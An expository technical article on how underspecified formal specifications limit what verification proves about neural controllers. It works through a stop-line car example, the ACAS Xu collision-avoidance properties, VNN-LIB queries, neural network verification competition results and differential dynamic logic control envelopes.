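# Underspecified formal specifications for neural controllers and what verification proves about them

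## When a controller specification leaves the outcome open

A neural controller is a trained neural network that maps the observed state of a system to an action. Engineers call the system the plant and model how its state changes under each action. The controller and plant form a closed loop because each action changes the state that the controller responds to next. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) lists autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power systems among the current uses, and reports a growing demand for proofs that such loops are stable and safe.

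Verifying a neural controller requires a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the system has to do. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) describe the usual procedure. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no, typically with a run that violates the property if the answer is no. A yes covers only the property as written. Controller specifications are usually underspecified, meaning that two controllers that behave differently can both satisfy the same specification. A verifier may therefore return yes both for a car that brakes early and gently and for one that brakes late and hard. How much a yes establishes depends on what the specification leaves open and how the verification method handles it.

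### Permitted sets

In its simplest form, a controller specification has a condition C, which picks out the states it covers, and a relation R, which pairs those states with acceptable actions. For a state s in C, the permitted set P(s) contains every action that R pairs with s. A neural controller π satisfies the specification if π(s) lies in P(s) for every s in C. Published formats often have this structure under other names. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), for instance, uses one formula for the states in which the controller must meet the specification and another for the actions acceptable there.

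Many requirements do not mention actions. For example, "the car must not pass the stop line" is a requirement on states. Seshia and colleagues recommend such end-to-end specifications for systems with learned components. Their example requires a vehicle to keep a minimum distance from every object, without referring to any learned component. Requirements over whole runs leave even more open. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot in an office building that must repeatedly visit two offices, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and go to the break room at some point. The formula does not specify a route or a time for the break room visit. To derive sets of permitted actions from such a requirement, someone has to use the plant model to work out which actions satisfy it.

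### A car and a stop line

A car approaches a stop line at 10 m/s. It can brake at up to 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². Its controller chooses an acceleration every 0.5 s and holds it until the next decision. The car must never pass the line. This example adds numbers to the stop-sign controller in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015), which teaches readers to use a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions.

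An acceleration a is acceptable if the car can hold it for half a second and still stop in time by braking fully afterwards. During the half second the car covers

10 × 0.5 + ½ × a × 0.5² = 5 + 0.125a metres

and reaches a speed of 10 + 0.5a. Stopping from speed v at 5 m/s² takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, which here comes to

(10 + 0.5a)² / 10 = 10 + a + 0.025a² metres.

The two parts add up to 15 + 1.125a + 0.025a² metres, and a is permitted when the distance to the line is at least that. The sum increases with a throughout the range from −5 to 2, so any non-empty permitted set is an interval starting at full braking.

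| Distance to the line at 10 m/s | Permitted accelerations (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 20 m | −5 to 2, i.e. every action |
| 16 m | −5 to 0.87 |
| 12 m | −5 to −2.85 |
| 10 m | −5 only |
| less than 10 m | none |

Accelerating at the full 2 m/s² needs 17.35 m, which matches the formula of Quesel and colleagues. In the version of their model with a free choice of acceleration, the controller may choose anything from −5 to 2 m/s² if at least 17.35 m remain, but a moving car has to brake fully if less remains. At 16 m their car therefore brakes as hard as it can, while the rule in the table would still let it speed up a little. Both rules keep the car behind the line. Several choices of permitted sets are thus compatible with the same requirement on states, and whoever writes the specification has to choose among them.

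The set of permitted accelerations also changes as the car moves. Suppose the controller chooses 0.87 m/s² at 16 m. Half a second later, the car is 10.9 m from the line, travelling at 10.4 m/s, and needs that whole distance to stop, so it must brake fully. If the controller had chosen −3 m/s² instead, the car would be 11.4 m away at 8.5 m/s and would need just 7.2 m to stop under full braking. The specification permits both decisions, even though passengers would notice the difference.

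### Four kinds of openness

The most familiar kind of open specification permits several actions in the same situation. When the car is at 20 m, for example, a network that brakes and a network that accelerates both comply.

When the car is 8 m from the line and moving at 10 m/s, every available action takes it over the line. A sensible specification therefore applies only to states from which the car can still stop, which at this speed means at least 10 m away, so it does not cover the state at 8 m. A person would still want the car to brake there, since crossing the line slowly is better than crossing it fast, but the specification does not include that preference.

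A specification also relies on assumptions about the environment that may not hold. The figures above assume a road on which the car can brake at 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the car that chose 0.87 at 16 m and then braked fully would need about 18.2 m to stop but have only 10.9 m. It would pass the line by more than 7 m without ever choosing a forbidden action. This case is awkward because the network may receive exactly the same inputs on the wet road as on the dry one. Quesel and colleagues include part of the uncertainty in their model. They let braking power vary within a range, compute stopping distances from the guaranteed minimum, and then add a disturbance factor for the road. Seshia and colleagues propose searching for assumptions simple enough for the system to monitor while it runs. Both approaches still require some assumption. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues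 (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robotic gripper for space debris whose requirements appeared satisfactory in simulation, until tests on a physical rig ran into the limits of the hardware.

Finally, the specification omits some aspects of behaviour entirely. The stop-line requirement does not cover comfort or fuel use, and it does not require the car to arrive. A controller that brakes fully 20 m from the line stops the car 10 m short of it, and still meets the specification if the car never moves again.

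A formal definition makes most of these openings easy to find. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines a neural feedback system by, among other things, a network, a plant model, a set of initial states, a set of admissible perturbations, a time horizon, a goal set and the unsafe states at each step. A run that starts outside the initial set does not meet the specification's condition, and a perturbation outside the admissible set breaks one of its assumptions. The specification contains nothing about what happens after the last step of the horizon or about quantities that are not part of the state.

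### Freedom on purpose, freedom by oversight

Much of this openness is deliberate. Quesel and colleagues write the controller's options as a nondeterministic choice, in a model called a control envelope, so that one proof covers many concrete controllers. Designers can then use the remaining freedom to make the ride smoother or reduce fuel consumption.

Circuit designers have used specifications that leave some outputs open for decades. Consider a circuit that receives a digit from 0 to 9 as a four-bit code. Four bits allow sixteen codes, six of which never arrive, and the designer does not care what the circuit outputs for those six. Each output line can therefore implement any of 2⁶ = 64 different functions, and the designer chooses the one that needs the smallest circuit. In *SAT-Based Complete Don't-Care Computation for Network Optimization*, Mishchenko and Brayton (2005) define a fully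 specified function as implementing an incompletely specified one if it results from assigning 0 or 1 to every don't-care entry. They distinguish input combinations that never reach a component from cases in which its output does not affect the circuit as a whole. On one benchmark circuit, an older method that used only some of the don't-cares reduced the number of literals (occurrences of variables, a rough measure of size) from 2,976 to 2,140, while their method, which used all of them, reduced it to 1,741.

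They also warn that the full set of don't-cares for one component assumes that the other components stay as they are. If a designer computes the don't-cares for several components and uses them independently, the circuit may produce wrong outputs. The same problem can arise well beyond circuits, but the permitted sets in the stop-line example avoid it because each relies only on full braking remaining available afterwards, which no permitted choice takes away.

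Other specifications leave the outcome open by mistake. Leveson's *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* describes a checklist for finding missing, incorrect and ambiguous requirements. The checklist began in the mid-1980s with 26 criteria and grew to more than 60, and trials on American and Japanese spacecraft gave evidence that it helps find important omissions. Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, give an example from 5G mobile networks. The standard does not specify what should happen when a legal command to release data sessions contains one outdated session identifier. One implementation frees a single session, while another cuts the device's entire connection.

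Dang and colleagues sort such cases by the number of next states the specification allows. A case with none is a gap, and a case with two or more is a fork. If we count permitted actions instead, the car at 20 m faces a fork, the car at 10 m has exactly one option, and the car at 8 m is in a gap. A gap needs a new rule, while a fork needs a narrower rule or an explicit choice. Whether either deserves attention depends on whether any run reaches the state and whether the possible resolutions differ observably. A car that starts with enough room and takes only permitted actions never reaches the gap below 10 m, but a car whose camera detects the line too late may start there.

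The count alone cannot show whether someone left the outcome open on purpose or forgot a rule, because the relation contains the same pairs in both cases. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements* defines consistency as the absence of conflicting requirements and of "undesired nondeterminism", but the relation does not record which nondeterminism is undesired. When Dang and colleagues gave whole specifications to frontier language models without further structure, the models mistook freedom that the standard grants on purpose for a defect in about a third of their findings.

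### Refinement

An implementation refines a specification if the specification allows everything the implementation can do. One specification can also refine another. In every state from which the car can still stop, the coarse rule of Quesel and colleagues permits a subset of what the table's finer rule permits, so it refines the table's rule in those states. Any network that complies with the coarse rule there also complies with the table's rule.

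An implementation refines a specification if it responds in every state the specification covers and takes only permitted actions in those states. Removing options is therefore not always refinement. Suppose a controller has two branches: accelerate at 2 m/s² if at least 17.35 m remain, or brake fully if at least 10 m remain. If the braking branch is deleted, the controller still does nothing the original forbids, but it has no response between 10 m and 17.35 m. *Theory of Programs* (2015) makes the general point that one branch of a choice does not always refine the choice, because the choice covers the states of both branches. The practical reason to prove refinement is that some guarantees carry over from a specification to everything that refines it.

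### States outside the condition

None of this settles what the car may do at 8 m. The literature on program semantics offers three conventions.

Under the first reading, anything may happen. *Angelic Processes* (2015) calls a program that behaves this way abort, and represents it as the relation that links every initial state to every possible set of final states. Refinement removes possibilities, and abort has all of them, so every program refines it. It is also called chaos or havoc. In *Unifying Theories of Reactive Design Contracts* (2017), a contract whose precondition is false is equal to chaos, and chaos usually stands for behaviour that the environment ought to prevent. On this reading, a controller that accelerates at 8 m has not violated the specification, and the fault lies with whatever brought the car there, perhaps the late camera. Don't-cares in circuits follow this convention.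 Dang and colleagues in effect follow it too, because they count implementations that respond differently in a gap as equally compliant.

Under the opposite convention, no outcome is allowed. *Angelic Processes* represents this by the empty relation and calls it a miracle, a program that nobody can execute. Verification models use it constantly. In the language of Quesel and colleagues, a failed test discards the run, so the proof covers only the runs that remain. If the model tests whether the car has room to stop, the proof excludes the car at 8 m, even though a real car could be there. Quesel and colleagues warn that in the extreme case of a guard such as a² < 0, which no real number satisfies, the safety property holds vacuously. They advise simple guards that are obviously satisfiable, and suggest adding a branch with no test, so that the controller always has the option to brake.

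Their own rule includes such a branch. Below 10 m, the coarse rule permits full braking, whereas the table lists no permitted action. The coarse rule refines the table there too if the empty entry means that anything may happen, but violates it if the entry means that nothing may happen. The two readings also behave differently when a designer combines programs. In the algebra of *Theory of Programs*, a choice between a program and the empty program is the original program, but a choice between a program and havoc is havoc.

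The remaining convention treats an unspecified case as an error. *On a New Notion of Partial Refinement* (2013) lets an implementation fail where its specification does not, provided that it leaves the initial state unchanged. This is reasonable for a database, where a failed transaction can leave the records unchanged. But a car at 10 m/s travels 5 m between decisions, and no controller can hold the car's state still while it reports an error. In control, the error convention therefore needs a fallback action, such as full braking, and choosing one amounts to extending the specification to the states it left out.

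A neural network follows none of these conventions by itself, because it is a total function. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) writes the closed loop as x⁺ = f(x, φ(x)), where x is the current state, x⁺ the next one, f the plant and φ the network. Each layer of φ multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies an activation function, and these operations are defined for all real inputs. The network therefore returns an acceleration at 20 m, where the specification permits many, and at 8 m, where it permits none. It also returns one for a car already past the line and for speeds that no car can reach. It raises an error only if engineers add a component that checks for one. Its output at 8 m depends on weights that training may have fitted to quite different states. Two networks can agree on every state from which the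 car is able to stop, while at 8 m one brakes and the other accelerates. A proof restricted to the specification's condition has the same result for both.

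## Input–output properties and what they leave free

The most common specification for a neural network pairs a condition on its inputs with a condition on its outputs. This is an open-loop property because it covers a single evaluation of the network, not its consequences. The output condition usually does not mention the inputs, so it permits the same outputs in every state that the input condition covers. To ensure safety, it must therefore exclude outputs that are safe in only some of those states. For the car approaching the stop line at 10 m/s, a property covering all distances from 12 m to 16 m can permit only accelerations that are safe at 12 m, which are −5 to −2.85 m/s², even though gentler braking would be enough at 16 m. Engineers can split the range into shorter pieces with an output condition for each, but they then have more properties to check.

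### Searching for a violation

A verifier checks such a property by looking for an input that breaks it. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) defines a query as a network N, an input condition P and an output condition Q, where Q typically describes the unwanted behaviour. The query is satisfiable (SAT) if some input x meets P while N(x) meets Q, and this x is a counterexample. If no such input exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT), and the property holds for every input that meets P. Tools report an UNSAT result as "verified". They may also return "unknown" because time ran out or the method was too coarse, in which case the property may be true or false.

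UNSAT is also the correct answer when P contradicts itself, for instance because someone swapped a lower and an upper bound. The property then holds vacuously.

One way to run the search is constraint solving. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed it for networks whose hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and returns max(0, z). It is active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative. Everything else in the network is linear, so once a solver has assigned a state to every unit, it only has to solve a system of linear inequalities. But n units have 2ⁿ possible combinations of states, and Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so the running time may grow exponentially in the worst case.

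Their algorithm postpones guessing each unit's state. Their running example has one input x and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), which add up to the output. Suppose the query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The algorithm starts with every value at 0. The output is too small, so the algorithm raises the output and the first hidden unit's value to 0.5. But that unit's sum is still 0, and a ReLU must return 0 for a sum of 0, so the algorithm sets the sum to 0.5, then x to 0.5 and the other unit's sum to −0.5. All constraints now hold, so the query is satisfiable, and the algorithm found x = 0.5 without guessing. On larger networks, it guesses a unit's state only after five repairs of that unit have failed to settle it.

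Other tools compute bounds on the outputs that the network can produce. In the same small network with x between −1 and 1, each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. These bounds don't prove that the output never exceeds 1.5, so a tool that used only them would have to return "unknown". If the tool splits the input range at 0, one of the two units is 0 throughout each half, and the output bounds shrink to 0 and 1, which proves that the output never exceeds 1.5. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best current tools combine a more refined kind of bound with splitting, and run both on graphics processors.

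### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested their algorithm on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict (keep the present course), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5° per second and a strong turn by 3° per second. The original design looked up the advisory in a table of more than 2 GB, which is large for certified aircraft hardware. The neural networks trained to replace the table take up less than 3 MB.

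The system uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it appears, its heading relative to the system's own aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network returns a score for each advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

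The table lists the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked. The column of advisories left open counts the advisories that may still have the lowest score under each property. The share of the input range is calculated with the bounds of property 7 as the full range, since that property covers every angle, distances up to 60,760 feet, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second.

| Property | Encounter | Requirement | Advisories left open | Share of input range | Result in 2017 |
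|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | Clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | 5 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Holds on 41 networks, 4 timeouts |
| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder | Clear of conflict does not score highest | 5 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Holds on 1, fails on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and closing | Clear of conflict does not score lowest | 4 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | Holds on 42 |
| 4 | Slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way | Clear of conflict does not score lowest | 4 | 0 | Holds on 42 |
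| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right scores lowest | 1 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ | Holds on 1 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict scores lowest | 1 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Holds on 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Neither strong turn scores lowest | 3 | 1 | Timeout on 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previously weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left scores lowest | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | Fails on 1 |
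| 9 | Intruder nearby, previously weak right | Strong left scores lowest | 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | Holds on 1 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict scores lowest | 1 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Holds on 1 |

Katz and colleagues drew opposite conclusions from the two properties that failed. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but they accepted the behaviour because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. For property 8, the counterexample confirmed that the network departed from the lookup table, as simulations had already shown, and they planned to retrain it. A counterexample establishes that the network violates the property, but deciding which of them to change takes further judgement.

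The ten properties leave much of a network's behaviour unconstrained. A network that ignores its inputs and always returns a score of 0 for weak left, 100 for clear of conflict and 200 for the rest satisfies properties 1 to 4, as well as properties 7 and 8, which each apply to a single network. Property 9 also applies to a single network, and a constant network can satisfy it by giving the score of 0 to strong left instead of weak left. Only two of the 45 networks must use their inputs to satisfy all their properties. One has to satisfy properties 5 and 6, and the other has to advise clear of conflict under property 10 but not under property 3. For the remaining 43, a system that always turned the aircraft left, even with no other aircraft nearby, would pass every check. It would do better on these checks than the real networks, most of which fail property 2.

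### Property 3 in detail

Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the aircraft, with a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians. The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960. In every such encounter, clear of conflict must not have the lowest score. The property permits all four turns, so it does not determine whether the aircraft turns left or right, or how sharply.

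The direction of the turn matters if the intruder also turns. Two aircraft that meet head-on move apart if each turns to its own right, but if one turns right and the other left, both swerve towards the same side. Property 3 allows both cases, and it also allows the direction to change from one decision to the next. Suppose the network for a previous weak left always advises weak right in these encounters, and the network for a previous weak right always advises weak left. Both networks satisfy the property, but the aircraft keeps switching between left and right turns. Katz and colleagues left for later work the closed-loop question of whether following the advisories prevents collisions.

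The property's input bounds also leave out the mirror images of many encounters it covers. Relative headings run from −π to π, and the property covers only those from 3.10 to π. An intruder with a relative heading of 3.10 is slightly off head-on. One that is off by the same angle in the other direction has a relative heading of −3.10, which the property does not cover.

At these speeds, the aircraft are also less than a second apart, since they close at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet. Even if a strong turn took effect at once, it would move the aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet before they met. If the aircraft are at the same height by then, the choice of advisory will rarely decide whether they collide. The property is more useful as a consistency check. Katz and colleagues wanted to confirm that regions where the system should raise an alert contain no stray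 inputs that produce a different result. A proof can rule these out, which testing individual points cannot do.

The check of property 3 covered 42 networks. It left out the three for cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and loss of vertical separation was at least 60 seconds away. In those cases, keeping the course may well be right.

### How much of the input range a property covers

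The share of the range that property 3 covers is the product of its shares of the five inputs:

- distance: 300 of 60,760 feet, or 0.00494
- angle to the intruder: 0.12 of 6.283 radians, or 0.0191
- relative heading: 0.0416 of 6.283 radians, or 0.00662
- own speed: 220 of 1,100 feet per second, or 0.2
- intruder's speed: 240 of 1,200 feet per second, or 0.2

This gives about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The box is this small because five moderate restrictions multiply together. More than 99.99999% of the network's input range therefore lies outside the box, and a proof of property 3 gives no information about the network's behaviour there.

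That figure is a poor measure of the proof's worth, because volume reflects neither likelihood nor importance. How often aircraft enter the box depends on traffic and on the system itself, since a working collision avoidance system should rarely let two aircraft come so close. The figure also depends on how the inputs are scaled, and it would change if the network took the logarithm of the distance as its input, even though the box would cover the same encounters.

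The volume a property covers is a poor measure of its importance. Property 1 covers about 8,000 times as much volume as property 3, but it concerns slow intruders more than 55,000 feet away and rules out no advisory. Property 4 has no volume because it fixes the relative heading at exactly 0. It still covers infinitely many encounters, in which the aircraft is catching up with a slower one on the same heading. But no real pair of aircraft keeps exactly the same heading, and a difference of a thousandth of a radian puts an encounter outside the property. To judge how useful a set of properties is, one has to list the encounters that matter and check which of them the properties include.

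### Writing the query in VNN-LIB

Many tools accept queries in VNN-LIB, a common text format. The network comes in a separate file, in a standard format for trained models called ONNX. In the notation of VNN-LIB 1.0, with Y0 as the score for clear of conflict, property 3 becomes:

```
(assert (and (<= 1500 X0) (<= X0 1800)))       ; distance
(assert (and (<= -0.06 X1) (<= X1 0.06)))      ; angle to intruder
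(assert (and (<= 3.10 X2) (<= X2 3.141592)))   ; relative heading
(assert (and (<= 980 X3) (<= X3 1200)))        ; own speed
(assert (and (<= 960 X4) (<= X4 1200)))        ; intruder's speed
(assert (and (<= Y0 Y1) (<= Y0 Y2) (<= Y0 Y3) (<= Y0 Y4)))
```

The last line describes the violation, in which clear of conflict scores no higher than any other advisory. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that VNN-LIB supports only satisfaction queries, so whoever writes the specification has to negate the requirement by hand. This is easy for property 3 but harder for property 8, which requires clear of conflict or weak left to score lowest. Property 8 is violated when at least one of the three other scores is below both of these. If the writer confuses "and" with "or" in the negation, the verifier can still answer the query correctly, but the answer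 is about a different property. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) presents an algorithm that generates the queries from specifications in a more readable language.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) also lists four gaps in version 1.0: it had no formal syntax, so tools accepted incompatible variants; it could refer to only one network; it could not state which kind of numbers the solver should assume; and it had no formal semantics to fix what a query meant. A specification could therefore be open because two tools read the same file differently. Version 2.0 supplies a grammar, a type system and a semantics, which Roy and colleagues also formalised in a proof assistant. A version 2.0 query declares only the sizes and number types of the inputs and outputs and does not name a model file. Roy and colleagues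 designed it this way so that a query constrains the function a network computes and engineers can reuse it for any network with a matching interface.

### Ties

Property 3 requires that clear of conflict does not have "the minimal score". Suppose clear of conflict and weak left both score 12 and the other advisories score more. The English wording does not settle whether this tie is a violation. In the query, the tie is a counterexample if the comparison is "<=", as above, but not if it is "<".

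If the query with "<=" is UNSAT, then for every input it covers, some turn scores strictly lower than clear of conflict, so the system never issues clear of conflict there, however it breaks ties. If the query with "<" is UNSAT, ties are still possible, and in a tie the advisory depends on the code that picks the lowest score. A program that returns the first of several equal scores would choose clear of conflict, because it comes first in the list of outputs. A non-strict comparison in the description of the violation also gives the stronger guarantee for properties that require a particular advisory. A proof rules out ties if the violation is "another advisory scores at most as much", and permits them if it is "another advisory scores less".

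Katz and colleagues describe their algorithm only for equations and non-strict comparisons, so it leads to the stronger reading. VNN-LIB 2.0 offers both strict and non-strict comparisons, but at least one tool in the 2026 competition, Agate, could not yet parse strict ones.

Near ties also cause trouble, because solvers usually treat scores as exact real numbers, while computers round them. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the query's constraints by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could then correctly prove a property while another found a "counterexample" that existed only because of the tolerance. The 2026 rules require the input to meet its constraints exactly, and the organisers recompute the outputs with a fixed program. If the outputs miss their constraints by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that reported the counterexample receives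 full points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that reported the property as true, so two tools can give opposite answers about a near tie and both score.

### Attempts to cover more inputs

Small boxes leave most of the input range unexamined, so researchers have looked for broader properties, including global ones that cover all inputs. Katz and colleagues define a network as globally robust if any two inputs that differ by at most δ give scores that differ by at most ε. To check this, a solver needs two copies of the network, one for each input, which doubles the number of ReLUs. They could check it only on small networks.

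Monotonicity also compares two inputs. It requires that an output never falls when a certain input rises. One of the 2026 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe requires networks that estimate sizes in databases to return larger outputs for larger inputs. Another checks monotonicity only around individual data points, for a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts. A third, monotonic_acasxu, has 50 queries on 31 ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50. This result is hard to interpret because the competition report does not yet describe the property that the queries test. If the property concerns individual scores, a violation need not affect any advisory, because the advisory depends only on which score is lowest.

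Global properties cover every input but constrain each output very little, because they restrict how outputs for different inputs relate to each other. A network with constant scores therefore satisfies both global robustness and non-strict monotonicity, whichever advisory it gives. Global properties are best combined with properties that require specific advisories in specific regions of the input space.

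Another benchmark, cersyve, covers an entire bounded state space for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network it checks combines a neural safety certificate with the controller and a model of the plant. Half of the 12 queries hold, and three tools decided all 12, but the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

A condition can also refer to the network's hidden units. An activation pattern specifies which ReLUs are active and which are inactive. Used as an input condition, it covers every input that produces the pattern. If the pattern fixes all units, the network is linear on those inputs and the solver doesn't have to try different ReLU states. Katz and colleagues describe an earlier method that relied on this by searching only inputs close enough to a given input that no unit changed state. A pattern that fixes only some units covers more inputs, but the solver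 still has to try both states for some of the others. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express such conditions because its queries may refer to hidden layers.

Activation patterns have a drawback as specifications because each applies to only one network. In the small example network, the pattern "first unit active, second inactive" covers the positive inputs. Swapping the two units leaves the network's function unchanged, but the pattern then covers the negative inputs. The ReluSplitter benchmark systematically uses this kind of freedom to rewrite networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify because their units change state more often. After any retraining, someone would have to work out again which encounters a pattern covers.

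When a controller works from camera images, nobody can write down which pixel values show an aircraft two metres left of the centreline. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark for a taxiing aircraft that avoids this problem by placing a neural network that generates images in front of the controller. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two variables between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. Engineers can then state properties in terms of the aircraft's position.

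A controller that never steers satisfies a safety property such as never steering away from the centreline, so it makes sense to pair that property with a performance property that requires some minimum correction. The taxiing benchmark bounds the output from both sides by requiring it to stay within a margin of a linear approximation of the controller. Nine tools decided all 60 queries, of which 59 hold.

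These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. They also depend on those images matching the generator's inputs, which is not guaranteed. A related benchmark uses a second network to estimate the distance shown in generated images of a vehicle ahead, and checks whether it matches the requested distance. The best tools found violations in 12 of 21 queries and proved that the distances match in eight. Either network could be at fault, but in both cases a proof about "all images at 20 metres" may concern images that show something else.

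### What verifiers can decide now

Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. In 2017, Katz and colleagues took about 110 hours to check property 1 on 41 networks, and their checks on four more timed out. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 queries, which covered properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. Three tools decided all 186, including property 7, and found that 139 hold and 47 fail. If the 2017 results are right, at least 35 of the failures involve property 2, and Katz and colleagues had already accepted the behaviour that violates it. The competition also checks properties 3 and 4 on the three networks that Katz and colleagues had deliberately left out, so a failure there would not necessarily be a defect.

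The field has also grown. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. The next year's competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 queries (94%). It also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network has. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. On six much smaller image classifiers, the same tool decided 38 of 60 queries, which the organisers had selected partly because they were hard.

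A "verified" answer also depends on the tool being correct. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample in the regular track. Most of these cases came from a single bug in Agate, but α,β-CROWN had one as well. Wrong proofs are harder to detect than wrong counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition does not yet require tools to supply checkable proofs. On one benchmark of image classifiers, the tool ACT reported all 200 properties as verified, while no other tool verified more than 123. ACT received full points because nobody produced a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had filtered out most queries with known counterexamples and warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools.

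## Specifications that permit a range of actions

A control envelope is a model of a controller that may take any permitted action. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) describes envelopes as programs that "deliberately underspecify" when and how a controller acts. An envelope gives each state its own set of permitted actions, so the set does not have to suit the worst state in a box of inputs. Engineers prove the envelope safe once, together with a model of the plant. The proof then covers any controller that stays inside the envelope, even one too complex to verify directly.

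### The stop-line rule as a program

Many envelopes are written in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. Its programs consist of seven constructs:

| Construct | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := e | Set x to the value of e |
| x := * | Set x to any real number |
| ?Q | Continue if Q is true, otherwise discard the run |
| α ; β | Run α, then β |
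| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α* | Repeat α any number of times, including zero |
| {x′ = f(x) & Q} | Let x change continuously for any length of time during which Q stays true |

The formula P → [α] S means that every run of α from a state satisfying P ends in a state satisfying S.

For the car, let d be the distance to the line, v the speed and a the acceleration. A is the strongest acceleration, B the strongest braking and T the longest time between decisions (2 m/s², 5 m/s² and 0.5 s in the earlier example). The stop-line rule then becomes:

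```
v ≥ 0 ∧ d ≥ v²/(2B)  →
[ (
    ( a := −B  ∪  ( a := * ; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A ∧ Room) ) ) ;
    t := 0 ;
    { d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0 }
  )* ]  d ≥ 0
```

Room is the condition that the car can hold a for time T and still stop by braking fully afterwards:

d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B)

If the car would stop before T ends, Room instead requires d to be at least v²/(−2a), the distance the car covers before stopping.

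The first line describes the states from which the guarantee applies. In each cycle, the controller either brakes fully or picks any number as its acceleration, and the test discards values that are out of range or leave too little room. The car then moves for at most T, and the constraint v ≥ 0 ensures that braking never makes it reverse. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* also combines arbitrary assignment with a test in its envelope for adaptive cruise control. The car behind may always brake fully, and under suitable conditions it may also keep its relative speed or choose any acceleration in a range.

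### Why every controller inside the envelope is safe

The proof needs an invariant, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside. For the car, the invariant is the set of states from which it can still stop without crossing the line, namely those with v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v²/(2B). The car's margin, m = d − v²/(2B), is the distance that would be left to the line if the car braked fully from now until it stopped.

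The invariant holds at the start because the formula assumes it. It also implies safety, since v²/(2B) is never negative and d is at least as large. What remains is to show that every permitted action preserves it. While the car moves, d falls at rate v and v changes at rate a, so the margin changes at the rate

m′ = −v − va/B = −v(1 + a/B).

Under full braking, a = −B and the margin stays constant. Under any other permitted acceleration, the margin shrinks while the car moves, so it is smallest at the end of the cycle or when the car stops. Room requires the margin to be at least zero at that point. The invariant therefore still holds at the next decision, and by induction the car stays behind the line for any number of cycles. The result also covers the moments between decisions, because the continuous motion may end at any time up to T, so every intermediate state is the final state of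 some run.

At a distance of 16 m and a speed of 10 m/s, for example, the margin is 6 m. Accelerating at 0.87 m/s² for half a second uses all of it, while braking at 3 m/s² for the same time uses 1.85 m.

The argument requires only that the chosen acceleration lie between −B and A and, unless it is full braking, satisfy Room. So the controller can be a neural network, a hand-written rule or a random number generator. It can remember earlier states, and engineers can replace it halfway through the journey. But it has to start inside the invariant, decide at least every T seconds and never leave the envelope.

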